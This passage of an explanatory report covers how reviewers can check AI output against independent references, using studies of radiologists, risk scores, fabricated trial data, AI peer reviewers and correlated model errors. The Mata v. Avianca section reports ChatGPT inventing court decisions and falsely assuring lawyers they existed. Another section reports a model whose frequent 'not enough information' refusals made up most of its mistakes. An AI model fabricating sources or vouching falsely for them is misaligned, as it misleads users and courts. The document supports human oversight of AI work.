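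The researchers estimated that treating the AI as separate evidence pointed the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases seeing the AI's prediction widened the average gap by 0.042. In another 25.1%, it pointed the right way without going too far, and the gap shrank by 0.095. In the rest, it pointed the right way but could overshoot, and the gap grew by 0.032. These effects almost exactly offset each other, consistent with the lack of an average benefit. The analysis uses the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI, and the researchers did not preregister this part of it.

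Reviewers of written answers can make the same mistake. The clinic's doctor would make it if she read "10 mg" in the guideline and then counted the AI's "10 mg" as a second opinion.

### Call workers and a faulty risk score

The radiologists' AI worked as its makers intended. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm gave people wrong figures for months, and the workers who used it did not know the figures were wrong.

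The county's child welfare hotline takes calls about possible abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool labeled a case "mandatory" if it predicted a high risk that the child would go into care, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those cases. The tool's database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so some families received the wrong score.

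De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores afterwards and compared them with the ones the workers saw. Most were equal or close, but enough differed to show how workers responded to incorrect scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Workers were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had the mandatory label, whatever score they saw.

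Social workers' visits to the families also supported the workers' choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at discounting scores that were too high. Across most of the score range, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with correct scores. They did somewhat better at the top of the range, where they investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label but 57% of those that should not have had it.

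Throughout this period the workers could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, where the information was correct. The error was in the queries that fed the tool. If the records had been wrong, the workers would have seen the same wrong information as the tool, and the call would have been their only independent check.

The workers may not have noticed that the scores were faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not. They may have reached the right decision by judging the call and the records themselves, despite the score. In that case, information from outside the tool protected individual families, but nobody learned from it that the tool was broken.

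The workers had also done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. They also wonder whether showing workers the tool's inputs would have backfired, because workers might have trusted that summary instead of opening the records. Many reviewers of AI work receive this kind of summary.

The study has the usual weaknesses of research on past decisions. Nobody assigned the errors at random, and the recalculated score is only a prediction. A few scores may differ because the records changed after the call, for example when investigators identified a different adult as the perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the faulty queries.

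### Invented patients in medical trials

The largest difference comes from a setting without AI. The journal *Anaesthesia* receives many reports of randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. A report normally gives averages for each group, such as mean age and blood pressure. A referee sees only what the authors chose to include.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, checked 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them he also had the individual patients' records, and for the other 373 he did not. In Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, he reports how many he judged to contain false data, and how many he called "zombies" because their data lacked all credibility:

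| | Trials with patients' records | Trials without them |
|---|---|---|
| Number checked | 153 | 373 |
| False data found | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| "Zombie" trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle brought unusual expertise to reading the summaries. He had devised a statistical method that looks for groups whose starting characteristics are too similar, or too different, to have come from random assignment. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, he used it in 2012 on the work of one researcher, and an investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers. In 2016 the journal decided to screen every submitted trial with it. So a skilled check of the shared material can expose fraud, but it seldom did among these 373 trials.

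The trials were not randomly split between the two groups. Carlisle had patients' records only when the authors supplied them, and the journal may have asked for them more often when a trial already looked doubtful. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, describes a rule under which the journal routinely asked for records from the countries that submitted the most trials, and for any trial it had provisionally accepted. A rule like that also makes the groups differ in more than what the checker could see. Some of the gap between 44% and 2% must reflect which trials were in each group.

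Selection would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. Even if false data were ten times rarer among the trials without records, at about 4.4%, 16 of those 373 trials would contain it, and Carlisle found six. Bramley's findings also suggest that problems are hard to detect from the paper alone. The problematic trials in his study all came from single hospitals and tended to have fewer authors, but he could not otherwise reliably tell them from the rest, and he concluded that identifying them often depended on the patients' records.

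*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how, for nine months from June 2023, the journal requested the data and code for every trial it sent to referees. Requesting them for every trial keeps the editors' suspicions from affecting which trials are selected, though authors can still refuse.

The patients' records help even though they are not strictly an independent reference. They come from the same authors, who may have invented them, but several hundred convincing patients are much harder to invent than a convincing average. For example, a spreadsheet can reveal blocks of values copied from one patient to another even when the averages computed from it look normal. Similarly, a reviewer who distrusts an AI's total may learn something from the rows it sums, as long as the fault leaves a trace there, which did not happen with the wholesaler's duplicated orders.

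Carlisle's verdicts are also one man's judgments. He knew when he had the records, and false data does not always mean fraud.

### AI reviewers that had to fetch the cited papers

Researchers can control exactly what AI reviewers of scientific papers consult. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. A quarter of the errors concerned citations. Some slightly misquoted a number from the cited paper, some credited that paper with the wrong method, and the most blatant reversed its conclusion. A reader who has only the manuscript often can't detect these errors.

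The researchers tested twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which has to retrieve the cited papers and compare them with each important claim. These are the shares of planted citation errors that Skepthical and its closest rivals found when all had detailed instructions:

| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, which must fetch the papers | 47% | 53% |
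| Claude Code, which may fetch them | 27% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, on its own | 21% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5, on its own | 18% | 58% |

Skepthical led by a wide margin in astrophysics. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, could have downloaded the same papers, but its logs show that it never did.

In machine learning the advantage disappeared, and the small differences among the top performers could be due to chance. Zubeldia and colleagues found that general knowledge of the field was enough to expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, for instance when a manuscript credited a well-known method to the wrong paper, but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics. Among errors that seemed to need the cited paper, the models were also better at detecting those in machine learning, probably because they had learned more of that literature in training. Skepthical, which read the cited papers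 in both fields, did about equally well in each.

The models already knew enough about machine learning to lower u, the missed-error formula's term for the share of errors that nothing on the page reveals, so fetching the papers could not lower it much further. What a reviewer knows can therefore substitute for what a reviewer looks up, and vice versa. Relying on knowledge the reviewer already has takes less effort, but an organisation can more easily require reviewers to look something up than to remember it.

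The astrophysics result has several limits. The researchers built the winning system themselves, and it combines models from three companies, so it differs from the other systems in more than its ability to fetch papers. The test used only 15 papers from each field, all posted on a single day. AI judges decided whether a review had found an error, and the researchers compared the judges' decisions with a person's for only one paper.

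### Testing whether a reviewer adds anything

All these studies compare groups, but a clinic that employs a reviewer needs to know whether she brings knowledge of her own. Her accuracy doesn't show this, because a reviewer who agrees with the AI on every easy case may add nothing, and one who makes many mistakes may still notice things that no AI system could.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome is the sum of two quantities and random noise. The algorithm sees only the first quantity but uses it precisely. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, yet the expert has information about the second quantity that the algorithm cannot supply.

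Their test checks whether a person's verdict still predicts the outcome once the algorithm's inputs are held fixed. Call the inputs X, the outcome Y and the verdict Ŷ. The hypothesis is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X, meaning that among cases with the same inputs, the verdict gives no further information about the outcome. If the data contradict this, the person must be using something that is not in X.

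The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the cases into pairs whose inputs are as similar as possible.
2. Count the mistakes in the person's real verdicts.
3. For each pair, toss a coin, and if it comes up heads, swap the two verdicts. Count the mistakes again, and repeat the whole exercise many times.
4. Work out how often the shuffled verdicts did at least as well as the real ones. If they rarely did, reject the hypothesis.

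The swap is fair because a person who knows nothing beyond X would be equally likely to give the two verdicts either way round. Suppose a physician sees ten pairs of patients with nearly identical test results. In each pair, one patient turned out to need hospital and the other did not, and the physician admitted only one of them. With no further information, she would pick the right patient half the time, and the chance of her doing so in at least nine of the ten pairs would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Pairs with the same outcome or the same verdict provide no evidence, because swapping the verdicts leaves the number of mistakes unchanged.

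Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract at a large academic hospital system. The algorithm was a common risk score calculated from nine inputs, the verdict was the physician's decision to admit or discharge, and the outcome was whether the patient, in retrospect, should have been admitted. Although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians, the test gave strong evidence that their decisions contained information the score did not capture, so an ideal system would use both the score and the physicians' judgment.

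Real patients are never identical, and loose pairing can create a false alarm. If L is the number of pairs and K the number of shuffles, the chance of wrongly crediting a person with outside knowledge is at most

α + (1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ) + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the chosen error rate, such as 5%, and ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from an even chance of either arrangement. With 100 pairs, 1,000 shuffles and an ε of just 0.001, the limit rises from 5% to about 15%. This is a worst case, but it shows why a close match matters.

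The test shows that a person has something to add, but not in which cases. A sequel, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), groups cases that a family of algorithms cannot distinguish, then checks whether human verdicts still separate them. In diagnosing a collapsed lung from X-rays, people were no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgment could improve predictions for nearly 30% of patients. It also added a good deal in cases where several models agreed, so agreement between AI systems is not a safe reason to skip the human reviewer.

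### College advisers, and verdicts that change the outcome

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tested this at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk and advisers met them and decided what to do. The data came from a randomised trial of this new advising programme, which 520 of 1,037 students received. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with these students and logged their actions from a list of 20, such as suggesting a change of timetable or career counselling.

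The researchers tested whether each of 20 kinds of adviser action was related to a student's later grades, or to whether the student stayed enrolled, once the information available to an algorithm was held fixed. Five kinds had a statistically significant relationship at the 5% level. From these results and the advisers' notes, the researchers estimated that two out of three actions were "plausibly" aimed at particular students using outside knowledge. The notes mentioned students' money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances, none of which were available to the algorithm. However, because the researchers tested 20 kinds of action against more than one outcome, one or two of the five results could have been due to chance.

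Advice is also harder to test than a plain prediction because it can change the outcome. If a certain kind of help raised every student's grades, it would be related to grades even if advisers had given it out at random. An adviser might also recognise a student in trouble and offer help that did no good, and the offer would still predict the grades. Schechtman and colleagues therefore treat passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, and they prove that records of past decisions alone cannot establish expertise.

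### How an organisation could test its own reviewers

Reviewing an AI's answer is more like prediction than advising if the organisation records whether the original answer was correct, rather than what happened after the review. A rejected plan does no harm whether or not it was sound, so the lack of harm doesn't show whether the reviewer was right to reject it.

The clinic could start with a sample of treatment plans that its doctors had already accepted or rejected, and look up the right dose for each in a source that neither the AI nor the reviewer had used. The sample would have to include accepted plans, because any missed errors would be in those. The clinic would then pair plans that looked alike in everything the AI had, including the type of drug, the age of the guideline, how clearly the guideline supported the dose and how confident the AI's wording was.

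The most useful pairs would contain two plans that each copied a guideline accurately, where one guideline had lapsed and nothing on the page showed it. A doctor who rejected the plan based on the lapsed guideline more often than chance would explain must have known something from elsewhere. If one guideline instead contained an obvious misprint, she could pass by reading carefully, which is a valuable skill but doesn't require outside knowledge.

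The clinic could use the same method to decide whether a pharmacist would add anything to the doctor's review. It would also match the pairs on the doctor's verdict, then see whether the pharmacist's verdict still predicted which plans were wrong.

Ordinary records may contain too few useful pairs. If a doctor rejects 3% of 1,000 plans, at most 30 pairs can contain one accepted and one rejected plan, and most of her rejections will probably be for mistakes that were visible on the page. With only four useful pairs, a perfect record would happen by luck one time in 16. To get more pairs, the clinic could give its doctors a practice set, with no patients involved, in which half the plans rely on outdated guidelines. The set would need to cover topics its doctors handle, because a doctor who knows the latest advice on blood thinners may know nothing new about antibiotics.

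## Which independent references can a reviewer consult?

A clinic that has tested its doctors still has to decide what they should consult besides the AI's own sources. Some second sources only repeat what the AI's sources say, though almost any second source feels like a check.

### A test for independence

A reviewer can test whether a reference is independent by tracing its information to where it originated, then asking whether the reference would still read the same if the shared document were wrong.

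Suppose the doctor with the 10 mg guideline wants a second source. The dosing card on the surgery wall also reads 10 mg, because a nurse copied it from the guideline. The specialist society's list reads 5 mg, because its writers had seen the new trial. A colleague might give either figure, depending on whether he learned the dose at this clinic or elsewhere.

A little arithmetic shows how much the origin matters. Suppose 2% of the clinic's guidelines are wrong, and the doctor finds a second source that agrees with the one in front of her. Say this source has its own faults, so that it agrees with a correct guideline only 95% of the time and happens to repeat a wrong one 10% of the time. The chance that the guideline is wrong despite the agreement is

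0.02 × 0.10 / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.2%

That is a tenth of the risk she started with. If the second source is a copy, both the 0.10 and the 0.95 become 1, and the risk stays at 2%. If half its entries are copies, the risk falls only to about 1.1%. A rough source with a separate origin is therefore more useful than a polished one with copied figures.

A source can be independent of one fault but not another. The payment company's total revealed the wholesaler's duplicated orders because it did not pass through the faulty import. But if the wholesaler's website had charged customers the wrong price, both the order table and the payment company would have recorded that price, and the two totals would have matched.

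### The lawyer who asked the chatbot

In March 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote a court filing for Roberto Mata, who said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline argued that Mata had sued too late. Schwartz's filing cited several decisions in his client's favour that ChatGPT had made up. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how the fake decisions went undetected despite repeated chances to expose them.

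A colleague, Peter LoDuca, read the filing for style and signed it without looking up any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not find most of them. The court also searched without success, and in April it ordered copies. Schwartz compiled what he had, and LoDuca signed that too.

Schwartz had tried to look up one of the decisions, Varghese, and failed to find it. He told the judge that he thought it might be unpublished, under appeal, or hard to get. A failed search is the result an independent reference should give when a case is fake, but he explained it away, as the Aeroperú crew did with the radio altimeter's warning. According to an encyclopedia entry on the case, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, ChatGPT had assured the lawyers that the cases "indeed exist" and were in reputable legal databases.

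That assurance fails the first step of the test because it came from the same program as the cases. A program that could make up a decision could just as easily falsely claim that it was in a database. The text of the decision was no better as a check. The fake Varghese opinion cited other decisions that a careful reader might have looked up, but several of those were fake too. When the judge asked for one of them, the lawyers reported that they couldn't find it.

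Ordinary references settled the matter. The clerk of the federal appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that the ruling was not authentic, and the docket number on it belonged to a different case. Schwartz could have made the same enquiry on the day he found nothing, which would have spared him and his firm a $5,000 fine.

### Searching before reading the AI's sources

Answering a question about the outside world usually starts with a search, and professional fact-checkers search differently from other educated people. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites and look up social and political questions. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and read down it, and they were often misled by features that are easy to manipulate.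 The fact-checkers skimmed the page, then opened new tabs to find out what others said about the site and its claims, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

In one task, participants had to find out who paid for a lawsuit in California. The fact-checkers quickly found credible answers, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fact checkers best historians, Stanford students at judging source credibility*. They also read through the search results before choosing one, a habit the researchers call click restraint. Leaving the page was not enough by itself, since some historians and students left and then searched badly, for example by clicking whatever ranked highest (Stanford News, 2017).

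The three groups differed in much more than their search habits, and two of them had only ten members, so the study can't show that lateral reading made the fact-checkers better. A later field trial by researchers from the same Stanford group gave stronger evidence that the technique helps. High-school teachers in one American city taught 271 pupils six lessons in lateral reading, and those pupils improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 pupils in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning pupils at random, so differences between the schools or teachers may have contributed.

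Checking an AI system's answer by clicking its citations is a little like judging a website by reading only that website. The reviewer can avoid this by searching in her own words and noting what she finds before she opens the answer. If she reads the answer first, she tends to search with the AI's wording. For example, if the system looked up a drug by its chemical name and missed a bulletin that used the brand name, a doctor who copies its phrasing will probably miss the bulletin too.

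A fresh search is good for finding newer versions, dissenting sources and pages that the AI's search program left out. It is little help in checking a claim that many sites have copied from one press release, and a planted document can turn up in the reviewer's results as easily as in the AI's. If the search engine puts a machine-written summary at the top, she should skip it, because a program wrote that from retrieved pages too. The search takes perhaps five or ten minutes on a familiar subject and much longer on an unfamiliar one.

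### Records, measurements and a number on a scrap of paper

Sometimes the reviewer can check the primary record directly, meaning the document that creates a fact or first records it. For a legal claim, this is the court's own copy of the judgment. For a published finding, it is the journal's current page, where a retraction notice would appear. Checking the record catches invented sources, misquotations and copying errors. It can't catch a fault in the record itself, since a trial with invented patients can still have a genuine journal page. Records can also be hard to interpret. A reviewer who finds the text of a law still has to know whether a later law has amended it.

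Rerunning an analysis on separately obtained data is more thorough but usually takes the most work, because somebody has to obtain the data. It reveals faults in how the first dataset was collected, loaded or cleaned, but not flaws in the method if the second analyst uses the same one. A quicker check is to compare a single total with one that another organisation keeps for its own purposes, as the wholesaler did. This takes one email but won't show where a fault is.

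Direct observation is independent almost by definition, since the number of boxes on a shelf doesn't depend on the stock list. But it covers only one place at one moment, so a storekeeper who knows which warehouse the person counting will visit can move boxes there the night before.

The easiest reference to consult is the reviewer's own estimate, provided she writes it down before reading the AI's answer. The AI used five pages to estimate that the planned tram line would cost £40 million. Suppose a reviewer remembers that similar lines cost around £30 million a kilometre and sees on the map that the route is six kilometres long. She would expect a total of about £180 million, so she would question the £40 million even if her own figure were wrong by half. An estimate like this is too rough to catch the wholesaler's 5% error. If she makes her estimate after seeing the AI's figure, she will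 probably drift towards that figure, as the radiologists did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Her estimate is also not independent if the costs she remembers come from the operator's earlier press releases.

### Who sends the question

Finally, a reviewer can ask the person or body concerned. Auditors have the most developed rules for this, because their job is to test accounts that are based largely on the company's own documents. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and the international body that sets auditing standards agree that evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. They also consider evidence an auditor obtains directly more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else.

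To confirm a bank balance, an auditor writes to the bank. International Standard on Auditing 505 requires the auditor to control that exchange by deciding what to ask and whom to ask, sending the request himself, and having the reply sent directly to him. The PCAOB's AS 2310, which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, likewise has the auditor choose the items, send the requests and receive the answers. For cash that a third party holds, it requires the auditor, rather than the company, to either confirm the balance or look directly at the records of a knowledgeable outside source.

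If the request letter states the balance and asks the bank to agree, a busy clerk may agree without checking. The international standard suggests leaving the amount blank for the bank to fill in, but warns that fewer people will reply because filling it in takes more effort.

The German payments company Wirecard shows why these rules exist. Its accounts included €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, that trustees supposedly held for it in Asian banks. In June 2020 its auditor, EY, announced that it could not obtain sufficient evidence of the money. Two Philippine banks named in the documents said that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents were fake. Within days the company admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

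The Financial Times reported that month that from 2016 to 2018, EY did not check directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held the accounts, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Both fail the test, because a forger would have produced the same ones whether or not the money was there. EY argued that the fraud was elaborate, involved several parties around the world, and might have defeated even very thorough procedures. That may be so, since forgers can also impersonate a bank, but it is much easier for them to fake a document that passes through their own hands than a letter sent directly by the bank.

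Reviewers of AI work can apply the rule about control. If an AI agent emails a supplier and reports that the supplier "confirmed" the price, the reviewer has only the agent's account of the reply. She should send the question herself, or at least read the reply in the inbox where it arrived. She should find the phone number or address somewhere other than the document under suspicion, because whoever planted a false document may also have supplied the contact details in it. If she calls a council to check a deadline, she should ask an open question, such as "What is the time limit for an appeal?", rather than a leading one, such as "It's 28 days, isn't it?" Even then, the answer may not be independent, because the clerk may be reading it from the same council web page the AI used.

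### A second AI model

Asking another AI system takes seconds, but it may not be an independent check, because two models can learn the same errors from the same text even if different companies built them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models give the same wrong answer, using existing collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, which covered 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models from the same company matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when their makers and designs differed, which is discouraging for anyone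 who wants two good models to check each other.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because even unrelated models will pick a wrong option that is especially tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum.

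They also tried to predict which pairs would fail together. Choosing models whose writing differed in meaning didn't help, because the score was about 0.14 for both the most similar and the most different pairs. A measure based on file compression worked better. Compressing two models' texts together saves more space if the texts share patterns of wording. After the researchers adjusted for simple differences in which characters the models used, the score fell from 0.167 for the closest pairs to 0.086 for the most distant. So choosing the second model carefully might remove about half of the excess shared failure.

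A reviewer's second model usually reads the same material as the first. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) reproduced that situation in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking*, giving several models the same evidence about 300 real claims and asking for one of four verdicts. The two larger models from different families, Qwen and Gemma, were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The larger Qwen model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims and was right on only 38 of them, so most of its mistakes were refusals to decide. Two models that are both too cautious will waste a reviewer's time, but they won't often persuade her that a false claim is true.

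A more worrying example from the same experiment involved the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet held only unrelated passages, one of which mentioned a prank website called React 365. Two copies of a small model, playing opposing roles, quoted this as evidence against the claim. A third copy, acting as auditor, agreed, and the system issued a verdict with a citation. A larger auditor from the same family rejected the passage.

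Asking the same model again is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on about three quarters of a set of hard science questions. Of those consistent answers, 48% were wrong.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 look for errors planted in code, tutorials and talks it had written. A review in a new conversation found 27% of the errors, and 31.5% of its complaints matched a planted error. A second review in the original conversation did slightly worse, finding 23%, with 21% of complaints matching. But a single review in the original conversation did about as well as the review in a new one, so the experiment shows little except that a second review in the same conversation doesn't help.

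There is also good evidence for using a second model. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) reports that one review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two reviews by the original model found 64 (42.7%). The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a stronger reviewer. Results also varied a great deal between runs, an unaudited program decided which complaints matched the planted errors, and both reviewers in the mixed pair missed the same 65 errors.

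Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, found a clearer benefit on 100 hard mathematics problems. A small Google model got 52 right alone and 64 after a review by a model from another family, which rejected only one of its 52 correct answers. When the Google model reviewed itself, it rejected 18 of the 52. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also reports that a panel of different models, each solving the problem alone, picks correct answers better than one model sampled repeatedly. The panel's shared errors were close to zero in mathematics but not in science.

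Mathematics suits this kind of check because the problem contains everything the second model needs. A guideline with a wrong dose may not contain what the model needs to find the error. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, changing the data source reduced approval of unsafe actions much more than changing the model did. A reviewer who wants a second model's opinion on a question of fact should therefore have that model search separately, without seeing the first model's documents or answer. She should then check where its sources came from, since both models may have found the same page. The extra computing is cheap. Tanveer's arrangement, including its outside reviewer, used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as the first model alone.

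### References for five kinds of work

The best reference depends on the work. These are starting points, and each still has to pass the test in the particular case:

| Work | What the AI and reviewer share | Reference to consult | What it can expose | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research report | The pages the AI cited | A fresh search, then the original record behind each key figure | Retracted studies, copied claims, a one-sided choice of pages | An error in the original record |
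| Legal brief | The AI's quotations and summaries of cases | Each judgment from the court or a law database, with a list of later cases that discuss it | Invented, misquoted or overruled cases | A stronger case that nobody looked for |
| Code change | Existing tests, and tests the AI wrote | Tests that someone writes from the original request without seeing the code | A misunderstood request, behaviour nobody tested | A mistake in the request |
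| Data analysis | The database and the AI's query | Another organisation's total, or a recount of a sample from paper records | Duplicate or missing rows | A fault that occurred before the two records separated |
| Clinical summary | The transcript or the stored patient record | The patient, the medicine packets, the laboratory's own results | Old prescriptions copied forward, examinations that never took place | Anything the patient has forgotten |

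The reference in the code row takes the most work for its size. Writing tests from the request can take as long as writing the feature, so teams tend to do it only for the parts where a mistake would be serious. Even a short version is useful. Before anyone opens the AI's code, someone who knows what the customer asked for can write down three inputs and the results they should give.

For the brief, by contrast, the lookup is quick, and Schwartz knew of free websites that would have done it.

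### When the references disagree

If the doctor's second source contradicts the guideline, the chance that the guideline is wrong rises from 2% to about 27%, using the earlier figures. This is because 1.8% of all guidelines are wrong and contradicted by the second source, while 4.9% are right but contradicted anyway. The disagreement is a strong reason to look further, but the guideline is still more likely to be right. A reviewer who rejected the AI's work at every conflict would reject nearly three good plans for each bad one.

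She should first check that the two figures refer to the same thing. The society's 5 mg might apply only to patients over 75, or it might be a single dose while the guideline gives a daily total. Totals from two organisations seldom match exactly, so the finance manager should estimate in advance how large a gap ordinary delays could cause.

If the conflict is real, the reviewer does better to trace both sides back to where they diverge than to count the sources for each, because a majority may consist of copies. The guideline leads to the original trial and the list leads to the 2025 trial, so a doctor can compare the studies behind the two numbers. International Standard on Auditing 505 similarly requires an auditor to investigate each reply that differs from the company's records, since some differences reveal a false account and others come only from timing or clerical mistakes.

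Some conflicts between sources won't be settled before somebody has to act. An organisation can decide in advance who rules on them and what happens in the meantime. A clinic might have the doctor phone a specialist and, if a short delay is safe, wait for an answer before treating the patient. Slides from the National Academies on using AI in systematic reviews recommend deciding in advance how conflicts will be resolved, along with the error limits and sampling checks. Without an agreed procedure, the person under the most time pressure is likely to decide that the inconvenient source is wrong.

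### Rationing the checks

Nobody can do all this for every answer. Looking up the dose in all 1,000 plans, at five minutes each, would take the clinic 83 hours. If there are 20 source errors and the check finds 60% of them, the clinic would spend about seven hours for each of the 12 errors it finds.

Checking sources instead of answers would save most of that time. If the 1,000 plans rely on 60 guidelines, someone can compare each guideline once with the society's current list, which takes five hours. One correction then protects every plan that uses the guideline. These comparisons won't reveal a plan based on the wrong guideline for the patient, or a bulletin that the search program failed to return, so some individual plans still need checking.

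Reviewers should make these checks where an error is likely and would do harm. Suppose 200 of the plans concern drugs whose official advice has changed in the past two years, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. Checking only these plans finds nine errors in about 17 hours, less than two hours for each. A check is worth making when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check would find it, times the harm the error would do, exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a reviewer can usually tell that a wrong dose would do more harm than a typing error in a covering letter.

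The clinic can check a small random sample of the rest to see whether its guesses about risk were right. If a reliable check of 300 randomly chosen answers finds no errors, the clinic can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. If it checks only 30 and finds no errors, the error rate could still be nearly 10% at the same confidence level.

Accounting firms ration review in a similar way. In Accounting Today's *False info, real problems*, firms describe doing more human review where a false statement would do more damage. Forvis Mazars, a large firm, has its staff compare AI output with the source documents, which the AI also used, and with professional standards and what the firm already knows about the client. For riskier audits, a partner from outside the team reviews the main judgments. At another firm, Armanino, the software requires a senior accountant to tick a box confirming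 that he has reviewed the work and agrees with its conclusions before he can continue. The tick records that a review took place, but not whether he consulted anything beyond the AI's sources.

### What European and UK rules require of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems are being phased in, requires providers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article explicitly requires that overseers have information from outside the system. One could argue that effective oversight depends on such information,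 at least where source errors are common, but the text leaves that to interpretation.

Article 26 requires an organisation that controls the data it feeds into a high-risk system, including documents, to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If a clinic's system counted as high-risk, the clinic might fall short of that duty by keeping a lapsed guideline in its files, even if a doctor carefully reviewed the output.

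EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain significant decisions made solely by automated means. European regulators' guidance says that token human involvement doesn't take a decision out of that category, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the UK, the test under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Guidance that the UK's data protection regulator issued before the Act comes closest to requiring an outside reference. It tells reviewers to weigh up the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take "other additional factors" into account, but it doesn't say that those factors must have a separate origin.

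The AI Act is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule requires a second reviewer but does not mention a second source. Two officers could each compare the same blurred photograph with the same wrongly labelled passport picture and both confirm the match.

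## Where does the comparison with pilots break down?

A doctor who checks a dose against the guideline the AI used is in much the same position as the Aeroperú crew asking Lima for their altitude. But her work also differs a good deal from theirs. Some differences make errors in the shared material harder for her to detect, and others give her chances the crew never had.

### The AI chooses what to read

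Engineers connect an autopilot to its sensors before the aircraft flies, whereas an AI research system picks its sources as it works. What it has already read affects what it searches for next and when it stops. The reviewer sees only the pages it ended up with, not those it passed over. This puts her in a worse position than the crew, because every page she opens may be accurate while the selection as a whole misleads her.

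In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far a selection of documents can stray from the full set. They ran a public research agent on 36 questions, each with a fixed set of documents for and against a claim. Every document had a score from −1 (against) to +1 (for), so they knew the average for the whole set. The agent worked on each question six times, three with the supporting documents at the top of its search results and three with the opposing ones there.

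In 49% of the 216 runs, the overall verdict (for, against or neutral) of the first two documents the agent opened differed from that of the full set. Changing only the order of the documents moved the average score of what it read by 0.58. Its early reading also affected its later searches, and by the fourth search, 64% of the paired runs, which had started identically, were using different queries. These effects could occur even if the agent's report cited its sources perfectly.

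The 49% is not an error rate for everyday use, because the experimenters deliberately made the rankings lopsided and a search of two documents is very short. In a larger test on medical reviews, with two other models and four searches per question, reordering the documents changed the average by only 0.24.

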